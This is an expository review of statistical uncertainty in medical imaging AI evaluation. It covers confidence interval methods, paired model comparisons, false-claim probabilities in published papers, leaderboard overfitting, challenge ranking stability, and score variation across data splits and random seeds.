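There are several methods for computing a confidence interval, and the choice matters on small test sets. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared the common ones on 12 segmentation and 12 classification tasks, with 19 trained models for each type of task. They measured each method's coverage, the share of its intervals that contain the true value, which should be 95%.

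Measuring coverage requires a known true value, which real benchmarks don't have. The team therefore fitted a smooth distribution to each model's results on each task and treated it as the truth. For each test set size, mostly 10 to 250 cases, they drew 10,000 artificial test sets from this distribution. They calculated an interval from each one and counted how many intervals contained the true score. The main results held when they fitted the distributions in other ways. But all 12 segmentation tasks came from the Decathlon, so the findings may not apply to very different kinds of images.

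For accuracy, the textbook formula with √(p(1 − p)/n) did poorly on small samples. When a model gets 10 out of 10 cases right, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating a standard error from each possible true accuracy instead of from the observed score. It includes every possible accuracy whose distance from the observed score is at most 1.96 of these standard errors. For 10 out of 10, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. For 425 out of 500, it runs from 81.6% to 87.9%, almost the same as the textbook interval.

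With 10 cases, the median coverage of the Wilson interval was close to 95%, while that of the percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled scores, was 91%. From about 25 cases on, the difference hardly mattered. For the mean Dice score, the best method at 10 cases was the t interval, which replaces 1.96 with a larger number when the sample is small (2.26 for 10 cases). Its coverage was 92.5%, against 88% to 89% for the bootstrap methods. Even with a correct interval, a score from 10 cases is very uncertain, as the median interval was about 0.5 wide for classification and 0.2 for segmentation.

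The percentile bootstrap was the most dependable method across all settings. The basic bootstrap, which flips the percentile interval around the measured score, nearly always had the lowest coverage of the bootstrap methods because its intervals were off-centre. The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) bootstrap often did best for means but failed badly for medians, where its coverage fell as the test set grew. BCa corrects for skewed data by leaving out one case at a time and measuring the change in score. For a median, this gives at most three different values, which are too few to calculate the correction from. This is a practical danger because SciPy, a widely used Python library, uses BCa by default.

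Some methods guarantee their coverage for any distribution of bounded scores, but they produce wide intervals. Intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, the best-known of these methods, were typically more than three times as wide as t or percentile intervals.

### How the metric and the averaging matter

André and colleagues also found that a reliable confidence interval requires fewer cases than a narrow one. With the percentile bootstrap, AUROC and mean Dice both reached a typical coverage of 92.5% at about 25 cases. But the typical interval for mean Dice did not shrink to a full width of 0.05 until about 250 cases. Balanced accuracy needed about 1,000 cases to reach that width, and the AUROC interval was still wider than 0.05 at 1,000. An AUROC from 100 patients can therefore have a reliable interval that is too wide to separate most competing models.

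Metrics that measure the distance between outlines needed more cases for reliable coverage than those that measure overlap. For the average distance between two surfaces, typical coverage reached 92.5% at about 75 cases. Distances have no upper limit, unlike Dice, whose worst score is 0, so a few badly outlined scans can raise the mean a lot. A small test set may contain none of these scans or too many. The skewness of the scores explained about 48% of the variation in how quickly coverage approached its target. The percentile bootstrap still gave reliable intervals for the median, which a few extreme scans barely affect.

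In classification, the number of cases needed depends on whether a metric pools all cases or averages over the classes. Accuracy, which pools them, reached about 94% coverage with about 50 cases. Balanced accuracy, which averages over the classes, needed about three times as many.

The worst failures occurred when one class was very rare. In one dataset, 98% of the images belonged to a single class. With test sets of 50 images, the team found that the percentile intervals for balanced accuracy had a coverage of 50% or less for 13 of the 19 models, and 8% for one of them. Test sets of this size contain on average one image of the rare class, and more than a third contain none. Resampling can't make up for missing cases, so the interval can be narrow yet miss the true value.

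André and colleagues turned their results into a decision tree for choosing a method. The tree splits first by type of task, then by how the scores are averaged, the metric and the number of test cases. They rated each method by its median coverage across models and tasks and its worst-case coverage, excluding outliers. A method was rated green if its median was at least 92% and its worst case at least 90%, orange if only the median was high enough, and red if the median was below 92%. Where every method was red, the tree may recommend none.

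The team doesn't present the tree as a full set of guidelines. The tree doesn't cover intervals for measures of spread, such as the standard deviation, and it assumes that cases are independent. If a dataset has several images per patient, even a method with a green mark can give too narrow an interval unless the researcher adapts it to resample patients instead of images.

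## When a lead over another model is real

A confidence interval shows how precisely a test measures one model's score, but a ranking depends on the difference between two scores. When two models are evaluated on the same test, that difference can be measured much more precisely than either score alone. The more often the models fail on the same cases, the more precise it is.

### Comparing two models case by case

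Suppose model A gets 440 of 500 cases right (88%) and model B gets 425 (85%). A's 95% confidence interval runs from 85.2% to 90.8% and B's from 81.9% to 88.1%, so the two overlap. The table shows two ways the models could reach these totals.

| | Models that fail on similar cases | Models that fail on different cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 420 | 375 |
| Only A right | 20 | 65 |
| Only B right | 5 | 50 |
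| Neither right | 55 | 10 |
| Chance that B is really as good or better | 0.1% | 8% |

A's whole lead of 15 cases comes from those that only one model gets right. The first column has 25 such cases, and A is right on 20. Two equally good models would rarely produce such a lopsided result, just as 25 coin flips rarely give 20 heads. In the second column, A is right on 65 of 115, which happens by chance far more often.

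Let p₁ be the share of cases that only A gets right and p₂ the share that only B gets right. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is

SE = √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n).

A's 3-point lead then has an interval from 1.1 to 4.9 points in the first column and from −1.2 to 7.2 points in the second. The second interval is as wide as if each model had its own set of 500 cases. The two original intervals overlap by the same amount in both columns, so we can't tell from the overlap whether A is better.

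The same reasoning applies to Dice scores and other averages. The variance of the difference between two models' averages is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so it is smaller when both models tend to score high or low on the same cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for language-model tests, points out that this reduction requires no extra questions. It recommends publishing the difference between each pair of models, along with its standard error and the correlation of their scores.

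When two models answer the same cases and each answer is either right or wrong, the usual significance test is McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that one model gets right and the other wrong. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) applied it to models that choose a medical specialty from a patient's own description. On 546 descriptions, the language models Gemini and Grok had overlapping confidence intervals. But Gemini alone was right on 17 descriptions and Grok alone on 6, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much only 3.5% of the time (p = 0.035).

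That would normally count as significant, but the study compared four pairs of models, and each extra comparison makes a chance result more likely. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest of the four p-values by four, the next by three, and so on. Gemini's lead had the second-smallest p-value, which the correction raised to 0.104. The lead is therefore doubtful because of the number of comparisons, not because the intervals overlap.

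### The probability of a false claim

Most papers publish only the totals, so readers can't fill in a table like the one above. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* gets around this by assuming a typical value for model congruence, which measures how far two models succeed and fail on the same cases. From this value and the published scores, it calculates the probability of a false claim, meaning that the second-ranked method is really at least as good as the first.

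In classification, the study defines congruence as the share of cases that both models get right. If a and b are the two accuracies and c is the congruence, then the numbers of cases that only the first or only the second model gets right are

x₁ = n(a − c) and x₂ = n(b − c).

The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before the test. Here, every combination of the table's four shares is assumed to be equally likely. After the test, the plausible values of p₁ and p₂ follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to 1, with parameters x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1 and n − x₁ − x₂ + 2. The team drew many pairs of p₁ and p₂ from this distribution and counted how often p₁ was no larger than p₂.

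The calculation can also be done without random draws, because p₁/(p₁ + p₂) follows a beta distribution with parameters x₁ + 1 and x₂ + 1. The probability of a false claim is the part of that distribution below one half. For large counts it is close to the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

z = (x₁ − x₂)/√(x₁ + x₂).

If two models score 86% and 85% on a 500-case benchmark, and both are right on 80% of the cases, then only the first is right on 30 cases and only the second on 25. The first model leads by 5 cases, but with 55 cases where only one model is right, chance alone typically produces a difference of about √55 ≈ 7.4. The second model has a 25% chance of being as good or better. With the same percentages on 4,000 cases, the counts are 240 and 200, so the lead is 40 cases and the typical chance difference is 21. The chance that the second model is as good or better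 falls to 2.8%.

For segmentation, congruence is the correlation r between the two methods' Dice scores across the test images. If the methods have mean scores m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the probability is

T(√n × (m₂ − m₁)/√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂)),

where T is the cumulative distribution of Student's t with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference in Dice score from one image to the next. With a standard deviation of 0.15 for each method and a correlation of 0.67, it comes to 0.12. A lead of 0.01 on 62 scans then has about a 26% chance of being false, and on 620 scans about 2%.

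The probability of a false claim is the chance that the new method is no better, given the lead that the paper reports. It can't exceed 50%, because the first-ranked method scored higher. It differs from a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a lead at least this large if the new method is no better, although with these priors the two values are often close.

### How many published leads are doubtful

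The team reviewed 347 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference, and two researchers independently extracted the data from each one. More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test. Many papers didn't report the size of the test set or had no separate test set, so the probability analysis covers fewer than 347.

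| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 126 | 221 |
| Papers in the probability analysis | 43 | 131 |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Median lead of the best method over the second | 0.01 (accuracy) | 0.01 (Dice) |
| Papers with more than a 5% chance of a false claim | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with more than a 30% chance | 58% | 25% |
| Test set needed to support a lead of 0.01 | at least 8 times the median | 10 times the median |

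A paper with a 6% chance of a false claim counts towards the 86% just as much as one with a 45% chance, so the 86% is not the share of claims that are false. Most leads with a 6% chance of being false are real. The share of papers above 30% is more worrying, because their scores give a reader little reason to prefer the new method.

Leads in segmentation papers are more likely to be real than those in classification papers, despite smaller test sets, because Dice scores vary less from image to image than right-or-wrong answers do. But a typical lead on a typical test set still doesn't clearly show that a new segmentation method is better than the runner-up.

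### How far to trust these percentages

The biggest weakness is the assumed congruence. For classification, the team measured it with five model architectures on 12 medical imaging tasks and found a median of 0.67, with a quarter of values below 0.47 and a quarter above 0.83. For segmentation, the team used the correlations among the Decathlon's 19 methods, which also had a median of 0.67. Two methods in the same paper may be more alike than these medians suggest, for example if one is a modified version of the other.

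The classification figure has another problem, because the possible values of congruence, the share of cases that both models get right, depend on the models' accuracies. Models with accuracies of 86% and 85% must both be right on at least 71% of cases (0.86 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.71), so their congruence cannot be 0.67. In such cases the team used the nearest possible value, here 0.71, which implies that the two models never fail on the same case. That is implausible, because a blurred or unusual image tends to be hard for every model. The adjustment also raises the probability of a false claim on 500 cases from 25% to 34%. If both accuracies are below 67%, it favours the leader instead, because it implies that the second model is never right when the first is wrong.

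The team repeated its analysis with the lower and upper quartiles of congruence and reached the same overall conclusion. In the example of 86% and 85%, even a congruence of 0.83 leaves a 16% chance of a false claim on 500 cases. The finding that many small leads could be due to chance therefore doesn't depend on the rough assumption behind the exact figure of 86%.

Most segmentation papers didn't report standard deviations either, so the team estimated them from the mean Dice score with the curve described earlier. These estimates can be far off for a single task. For the hippocampus outlines of El Jurdi and colleagues, the curve predicts a standard deviation of about 8 points, but the measured value is 2.8. A lead of 1 point (0.01) on 62 scans would have roughly a 12% chance of being false with the predicted value and less than a 0.1% chance with the measured one. However, the team found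 that the overall result held across a range of plausible standard deviations.

All the papers come from one conference in one year, and only a third of the classification papers gave enough information for the calculation. The formulas also assume independent cases and treat the trained models as fixed. Because they leave out training instability, they probably understate the uncertainty about whether a training method is better.

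Researchers who have their own results don't need to assume a value for the congruence. *Claims Reloaded*, an online tool from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), applies the method to a file with each model's score on every case. Peer reviewers, who usually see only the published figures, can enter those instead. In both cases, the tool reports the probability of a false claim.

### Why the best of many entries scores too high

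The calculations so far compare two models, but a leaderboard may have hundreds, and the one at the top is there partly by luck. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates this with a competition to predict coin flips. Each entrant has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 flips right. With 1,000 independent entrants, the chance that at least one of them does so is 18%. The organisers might then announce a method with 90% accuracy for a task on which no method can be expected to do better than 50%.

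They also calculated the expected winning score when every entry has a true accuracy of 90% and the entries make independent errors.

| Entries | Test cases | Expected winning score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 91.4% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 91.7% |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 92.9% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 91.0% |

Increasing the number of entries from 100 to 5,000 adds only 0.6 points to the winning score, while cutting the test set from 10,000 to 1,000 cases adds almost 2. Chance can therefore still inflate the winning score in a competition with few entries if the test set is small. If 12 teams, each with a true accuracy of 85%, made independent errors on 200 cases, the winner would be expected to score about 89%.

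An inflated winning score makes later progress harder to see. In the example with 1,000 entries and 3,000 test cases, suppose a new model has a true accuracy of about 91.1%, higher than any other model's. It has only a 10% chance of reaching the expected winning score of 91.7%, so a researcher who compares the two scores will usually conclude that the better model is worse.

Real entries don't make independent errors, because teams use the same training data and often the same pretrained networks. When Møllersen and Holsbø simulated correlated errors, the expected winning score with 1,000 entries and 3,000 cases fell from 91.7% to 91.4%. It fell further, to 91.0%, when the entries also differed in true accuracy. The winning score is still inflated, but less than in the coin-flip example.

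The effect can be larger for a rare disease. In a 2020 Kaggle competition on detecting melanoma, fewer than 2% of the images showed melanoma, and the winner had an AUROC of 0.949 on 7,687 test images. Møllersen and Holsbø found a set of true AUROCs that would make such a winning score likely, and the highest was 0.899. They assumed that the models' errors were independent, so the real inflation was probably smaller than 0.05. They don't dispute that the winning team deserved first place, and they note that it used several techniques known to reduce overfitting.

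### Reusing the same test set

Picking the best entry inflates its score even if every team submits only once. Repeated submissions can inflate scores further, because a team that sees its score after each change will keep the changes that raise it, and some of those changes help only on the cases in that test set. Information about the test set gradually leaks into the model this way, even if nobody looks at the answers.

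Kaggle limits how much teams can tune their models to the test set by using two test sets. Teams see only their public leaderboard scores during the competition, and the private leaderboard decides the final ranking. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes a competition in which some of the top 100 teams on the public leaderboard dropped sharply, while teams that hadn't tuned their models to it rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

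Kooklan (2026), in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, analysed a single entry in a Kaggle competition to measure muscles in ultrasound images. The competition scored entries by their error on 103 public and 206 private test images. After finishing 69th of 690 teams, Kooklan checked whether 65 individual changes to the entry had the same effect on the public and private leaderboards.

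Of the 65 changes, 45 moved the public and private scores in the same direction. Large changes were fairly dependable. Of the 29 that shifted the public score by at least 0.01, 23 moved the private score the same way. But only 9 of the 20 small corrections made late in the competition did so, about what chance would give. The corrections in the final entry improved its public score from 0.248 to 0.239 (lower is better) but made its private score very slightly worse.

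Tuning to the public leaderboard also led Kooklan to reject a real improvement. Newer versions of one of the networks did worse on the public images, so the old one stayed in the entry, but the angles the newer versions measured would have improved the private score. This is one entry described by its own author, and the size of the effect will differ elsewhere, but the case is useful because competition reports rarely show how individual decisions turned out.

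In five of the eight Kaggle medical competitions from the 2022 review described earlier, the winner's lead over the top-10% mark was smaller than the noise between the two leaderboards. In a sixth, the lead was smaller than the apparent overfitting.

Some evidence also suggests that rankings hold up better than scores when a test set is reused. Møllersen and Holsbø describe a study in which researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two heavily used benchmarks of everyday images. Accuracy fell by around 10%, but the best methods stayed in the same order. Møllersen and Holsbø suggest this may be because overfitting to a reused test set is slower when the task has multiple classes and when the models are similar. The result is reassuring for comparisons between similar models on large test sets, but less so for medical benchmarks with a few hundred cases, where one or two cases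 can decide the order.

### How stable competition rankings are

Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) published the first large study of rankings in medical imaging competitions, known as challenges, in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*. They collected 150 challenges held up to the end of 2016, with 549 tasks and a median of only 20 test cases. For 56 segmentation tasks from 2015, they obtained each algorithm's score on each case, so they could recalculate the rankings.

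"Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care" drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of the test cases for each task and ranked the algorithms again on each sample. With the Dice score, first place was stable in only 21% of the tasks. In the median task, 15% of the other teams each came first in at least 1% of the samples. Leaving out a single test case was sometimes enough to change the winner. In one task, two thirds of the losing teams could each have come first if the organisers had left out the right case.

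These results show that an exact ranking from 20 cases gives little information about the difference between algorithms in neighbouring places. They don't show that the winner was wrong in 79% of the tasks, because an algorithm that loses first place in a few bootstrap samples may still be the one most likely to be best.

Rankings also changed with decisions unrelated to the algorithms. In one task, switching from the full Hausdorff distance to the variant that ignores the most extreme 5% of distances moved the last of ten algorithms to first place. When several experts had outlined the same images, the choice of expert changed the Dice ranking in 15% of comparisons and the ranking by the Hausdorff variant in 62%. These percentages are rough because only four tasks had outlines from several experts.

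Some scoring rules rewarded teams for leaving out difficult cases. If the organisers average only the submitted results, a team can raise its algorithm's mean by withholding the worst ones. Maier-Hein and colleagues found that a quarter of the 419 losing algorithms could have come first this way. Organisers can easily prevent this, for example by giving a missing result the worst possible score.

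*Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 249 challenges from 2018 to 2023 and found a median of 102 test cases, five times as many as in the earlier study. If scores are equally variable, this makes confidence intervals a little less than half as wide. But segmentation tasks had a median of 72 cases, which is too few to confirm a typical lead of 0.01. The inflation of the winning score also varies a lot, because the median challenge had 12 teams while those on Kaggle averaged 1,289 participants.

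Challenge organisers now have standard ways to show how uncertain a ranking is, including the software in Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021), *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*. Some winners stay first when the ranking is recalculated. In a challenge on outlining lymph nodes in the chest, *LNQ 2023 challenge* (2024) reports that the winning team came first in all 1,000 bootstrap samples and under every ranking method tried.

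In other challenges, only part of the ranking is reliable. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) analyses a challenge on eye scans of people with macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. In the first task, the winner differed significantly from every other team on McNemar's test, but the intervals for third to ninth place overlapped substantially. In the second task, predicting how the disease would progress, no two teams differed significantly. The same team won both tasks, but only its win in the first is good evidence that its method was better.

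A ranking can also depend on who else takes part. Suppose team A comes first and team B second in one task, and the reverse in another, so they tie on average rank. If someone then enters a slightly worse copy of B, A drops to third in the second task while B keeps its places, and B wins overall. Near-copies are a practical concern. The organisers of ToothFairy2, a dental-scan challenge, suspected afterwards that one group had used several accounts to get around a rule, according to a passage quoted in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). They plan to check accounts more strictly and detect near-duplicate submissions automatically.

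A newer approach groups teams into tiers instead of relying on exact ranks. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) did this for FOMO25, a challenge in which 19 models had to detect strokes, outline brain tumours and estimate a patient's age from brain scans. Teams could submit to a validation set as often as they liked but had only one attempt per task on the test set, so they could not tune to it.

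To compare two teams, the organisers randomly swapped their predictions patient by patient and recalculated the difference in rank, 100,000 times for each pair. If the teams are equally good, the real difference should look like one of these shuffled differences. Teams without a significant difference could share a tier. The organisers' baselines and the ten models trained only on the challenge's own data fell into five tiers, with the team FOMO2JOMO alone at the top. The stroke task, with 320 test scans, separated the teams least well, and the age task, with 800, separated them best.

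The overall tiers need careful reading too. The organisers combined the three tasks by taking the largest p-value, so that a team would count as better only if it won on all three. But FOMO2JOMO came fourth in outlining tumours, with a mean Dice score of 0.095, against 0.261 for the team in second place overall. This may have happened because the tests were two-sided, and a two-sided test detects a difference regardless of which team is ahead. A hospital that wants to outline tumours should look at the results for that task, where a different team came first.

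## How scores change when a model is retrained on another split

The ranking studies above resampled the test cases but left the trained models unchanged. If researchers randomly split the whole dataset again and retrain, the models change too. Hamou, Kernbach and colleagues (2026), in *Classification of recurrence status after surgical treatment of chronic subdural hemorrhage*, did this with the hospital records of 564 patients who had surgery for a slow bleed between the brain and the skull. Their model predicts which patients will need another operation. They trained it on 422 patients, tested it on the other 142 and got an AUROC of 0.688. They then drew 20 new random splits of the same size and retrained the model on each. The AUROC ranged from 0.640 to 0.804, with a mean of 0.707. If one paper reported the lowest of these scores and another the highest, readers would think the second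 had a much better method.

### What changes in a new split

A new split puts different patients in the test set, and they may be easier or harder to classify. It also changes the examples the model learns from. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, often changes as well. It determines the starting values of a neural network's parameters and the order of the training cases. Researchers can change either the split or the seed while keeping the other fixed, so *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) distinguishes a data seed, which controls the split, from a model seed.

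The training and test sets also depend on each other, because every case in the test set is missing from the training set. *Classification performance bias between training and test sets* found that, in a small set of mammograms, splits with a higher AUROC in cross-validation on the training set tended to have a lower AUROC on the test set for four types of logistic regression. One likely reason is that when the difficult cases fall into the test set by chance, the easy ones stay in the training set, so a good score during development can mean that the test will be hard. Two support vector machines did not show this pattern.

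### Evaluation noise and training instability

Eve and colleagues divide the variance of a test score into two parts. If S is the score of a trained model g and R(g) is the model's true performance, then

Var(S) = E[Var(S | g)] + Var(R(g)).

The first term is the evaluation noise, averaged over all the models that training might produce, and the second is the training instability. The two add up because a given model's test score, averaged over possible test sets, equals its true performance.

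Take method A from the invented example near the start, whose five training runs yield models with true accuracies of 78%, 80%, 82%, 84% and 86%. The average squared distance from the mean is 8, so training instability has a standard deviation of √8 = 2.8 points. On 200 test cases, evaluation noise has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The standard deviation of the score is therefore

√(2.8² + 2.7²) = 3.9 points.

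One split might produce the 78% model and test it on slightly hard cases, for a score of 75%. Another might produce the 86% model and test it on slightly easy cases, for a score of 88.5%. These scores are 13.5 points apart, although each is within one standard error of its model's true accuracy. A gap that large would be extreme, but the median gap between two splits would still be nearly 4 points. With 2,000 test cases, evaluation noise falls to 0.9 points, but total noise falls only to 3.0 because a larger test set doesn't make training more stable.

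In the hospital records, most of the variation seems to be evaluation noise. The original AUROC of 0.688 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.590 to 0.772, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.046. A single trained model's score would vary by about that much across new groups of 142 patients. When the model was retrained on each of the 20 splits, its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.041, which is slightly smaller because any two test sets share about a quarter of their patients. For the same reason, repeated splits of one dataset understate how much the score would vary across new datasets. Hamou and colleagues also kept the model's settings fixed, so their result leaves out any variation from tuning.

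The ranking of their models was also unstable. The main model, which combines many decision trees and uses 31 variables, had an AUROC of 0.713 in cross-validation on the training set, against 0.699 for a logistic regression with six variables. On the 142 test patients, the logistic regression scored 0.766 and the main model 0.688. This difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.056), so neither ranking is well established.

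Other studies of small datasets have also found large variation. An, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, repeatedly split MRI data from 167 and 258 patients with brain tumours and warned against relying on a single split. In *Label fusion and training methods for reliable representation of inter-rater uncertainty* (2022), the Dice scores of 40 models trained on 40 random splits of a spinal cord dataset had a standard deviation of 12.8%. The paper notes that deep learning studies rarely repeat the split, probably because a single training run can take days.

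*Increasing transparency in machine learning through bootstrap simulation and shapely additive explanations* reports AUROCs from 0.771 to 0.947 for one method on different splits of clinical data, and warns of such variation in datasets with fewer than 10,000 patients. Ranges are hard to compare between studies because they grow with the number of splits. For example, the average range of values drawn from a normal distribution is 3.7 standard deviations for 20 draws and 6.5 for 1,000.

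### Which source of variation is largest

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the variation from each source of randomness by changing that source alone, 200 times for most sources. They used two image tasks, two text tasks and one biomedical task, which was to predict whether a protein fragment binds to an immune system molecule. To vary the data, they trained on a bootstrap sample of the cases and tested on cases that weren't in it.

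The choice of data caused the most variance in scores. The parameters' starting values generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training cases. Repeating the hyperparameter search from scratch caused about as much variance as the starting values, even though each search could try up to 200 settings. These contributions aren't independent, so they don't add up to the total variance.

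A new split changes both the training and test data, so this result alone doesn't show which matters more. For the three classification tasks, the team compared the observed standard deviations with √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard deviation expected from the limited number of test cases alone. The two were close, so most of the variation between splits came from testing on a limited number of cases, as it did with the hospital records.

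The team also found that published improvements over the previous best method on the same tasks averaged about twice the standard deviation of a single score. If two equally good methods each have one independent score, the new one will appear to lead by at least that much about 8% of the time. In the team's simulations, accepting a new method only if it led by that margin in a single run gave false positives in about 10% of cases and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements.

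*Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026), a paper on network data outside medicine, found a similar pattern. Scores on five datasets had a standard deviation of 0.56 to 1.00 points across splits, and 0.25 to 0.50 points across seeds on a fixed split. The variance from the seed was between a fifth and about half of the variance across splits.

Measurements on medical images also suggest that the seed often matters less than the test set. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) trained each of its retinal photograph models with three seeds and tested them on the same 656 images. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.2 to 0.7 points. At an accuracy of 91%, evaluation noise on 656 images is 1.1 points, so error bars based only on seeds would be too short.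 In *Nanopath* (2026), the overall scores of pathology models had a standard deviation of at most 0.0023 across three seeds.

The seed can still matter for metrics that depend on a threshold. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) examined models that find defects such as pen marks and folds in tissue images. On one such metric, the variation across seeds was 0.0133, two thirds of the improvement under study. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, stayed stable, but the runs differed in how they balanced the two. The paper suggests, as its own rule of thumb, not reporting a difference as a finding if it is smaller than about twice the standard deviation across seeds.

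### What repeated runs on one split leave out

Many papers train a network several times on the same split and report the mean score. Eve and colleagues explain why this removes only part of the evaluation noise. Some of the noise changes from run to run, because each trained model gets different test cases wrong. Averaging ten runs divides that part of the variance by ten. The rest is common to all the runs, so averaging can't reduce it. If the test cases happen to be easy, for example, every run will score too high. The ten scores may lie close together even though a different test set would have shifted all of them.

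Bouthillier and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the mean of k runs that share some source of variation. If a single run has a variance of σ² and the average correlation between runs is ρ, then

Var(mean) = σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ².

As k grows, the first part shrinks toward zero and the second approaches ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, the mean of even a thousand runs has about half the variance of a single run, the same as the mean of two independent runs. Similarly, when the team varied only the starting values in its experiments, the mean of up to 100 runs was at best about as precise as the mean of two independent runs.

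A single run can also mislead because training occasionally fails. Eve and colleagues compared two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, at predicting star ratings from restaurant and shop reviews. BERT had slightly higher mean accuracy, but XLM-RoBERTa won roughly 70% to 85% of single-split comparisons. Its mean was lower because it sometimes did very badly. More test data didn't solve this, because the single-split results were already accurate for a typical run. Which model is better depends on the user, since someone who can detect a failed run and train again might reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa.

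### An audit of depression detection

E-DAIC is a dataset of interviews with 275 people, with depression labels based on a questionnaire. Researchers use it to test whether models can detect depression from speech audio, video or the words a person says. Its official split has 163 people for training, 56 for validation and 56 for testing, and most papers report a score on the test set. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) examines whether this test can support a detailed ranking of models.

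Each of the 96 model configurations combined one of eight sets of inputs, one of two ways of summarising an interview and one of six learning methods. The inputs were audio, video, text and mixtures of these. One mixture also included a depression score from a large language model. The metric was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for people with and without depression.

Ishikawa and Duke gave each configuration two scores. The first came from five-fold cross-validation on the 219 people outside the official test set. They divided these people into five parts, then trained on four and tested on the fifth until each part had been the test set once. They repeated this with three seeds, which produced 15 models per configuration. For the second score, they averaged the 15 models' predictions on the official test set. They then ranked the configurations by each score.

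| Comparison of the two rankings | Result |
|---|---|
| Official-test rank of the cross-validation winner | 20th |
| Cross-validation rank of the official-test winner | 41st |
| Configurations in both top threes | 0 |
| Configurations in both top fives | 1 |
| Median change in rank | 15.5 places |
| Pairs of configurations in reversed order | 25% |

Across all 96 configurations, Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, was 0.64. Spearman's correlation, which does the same with ranks, was 0.70. Kendall's correlation, which compares the order of pairs, was 0.49. All three would be 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated rankings.

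About three quarters of configuration pairs kept their order, so cross-validation predicted the official ranking to some extent. Two rankings can agree this much and still have completely different top threes. Separating weak configurations from strong ones also raises the correlation across all 96, and is probably easier than ordering the best few correctly.

To see how much the ranking depended on the 56 test participants, Ishikawa and Duke drew 4,000 bootstrap samples of them. The official winner came first in 32.3% of the samples, and the 95% range for its rank was 1 to 19. If all 96 configurations were equally good, each would come first about 1% of the time, so the win is some evidence in the winner's favour. But 32.3% isn't the probability that it is the best configuration, because the samples come from the same 56 people on whom it had already come first, which gives it an advantage.

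The two rankings may disagree for reasons other than chance. Ishikawa and Duke caution that the official test set also differs systematically from the rest of the data, so some configurations may really be better for the kind of people in it. Comparing the two rankings can't separate this effect from random variation. The bootstrap avoids the problem because it uses only the test participants, so it gives clearer evidence that 56 people are too few for a detailed ranking. The audit doesn't call the official split worthless, but it advises against treating a narrow win on it as proof of a better method.

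Ishikawa and Duke also tested a few models on all 275 people, leaving out one person at a time and training on the rest. Their best model combined the transcript with the language model's depression score and reached a macro-F1 of 0.723, which is lower than many published scores on the official test set. The depression score alone had a lower macro-F1 (0.686) but a higher AUROC (0.825 against 0.768), so the ranking of these two models depends on the metric even when every participant is tested.

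Retraining a model on another split of the same dataset can't show how it will do on different data. One model in the audit had an F1 score of about 0.95 in cross-validation on a set of Chinese interviews, but its macro-F1 on another Chinese dataset was 0.265.

### Why scores from different splits can't be ranked

Suppose a new method is truly 1 point better than an old one, and each score has a standard deviation of 2 points across splits. If each paper draws its own split, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the worse method will score higher 36% of the time. If both methods use the same split and their scores have a correlation of 0.8 across splits, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.3 points, and the worse method will score higher 21% of the time.

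*Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) tested methods for spotting bad nuts on five data splits. The best method's balanced accuracy ranged from 83.8% to 88.9%, and the other leading methods' scores tended to rise and fall on the same splits. A method tested on an easy split could appear several points better than an equally good one tested on a hard split. Testing methods on the same split helps, but their ranking can still depend on which split is used, as no method won on all five.

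Lowering the X-ray dose of a CT scan protects patients but makes the images noisier, so researchers train models to remove the noise. Eulig, Ommer and Kachelrieß (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning‐based low‐dose CT image denoising algorithms*, found that most papers on these models use one of two related public datasets, but each team splits the data in its own way. They conclude that, as a result, the published scores aren't comparable.

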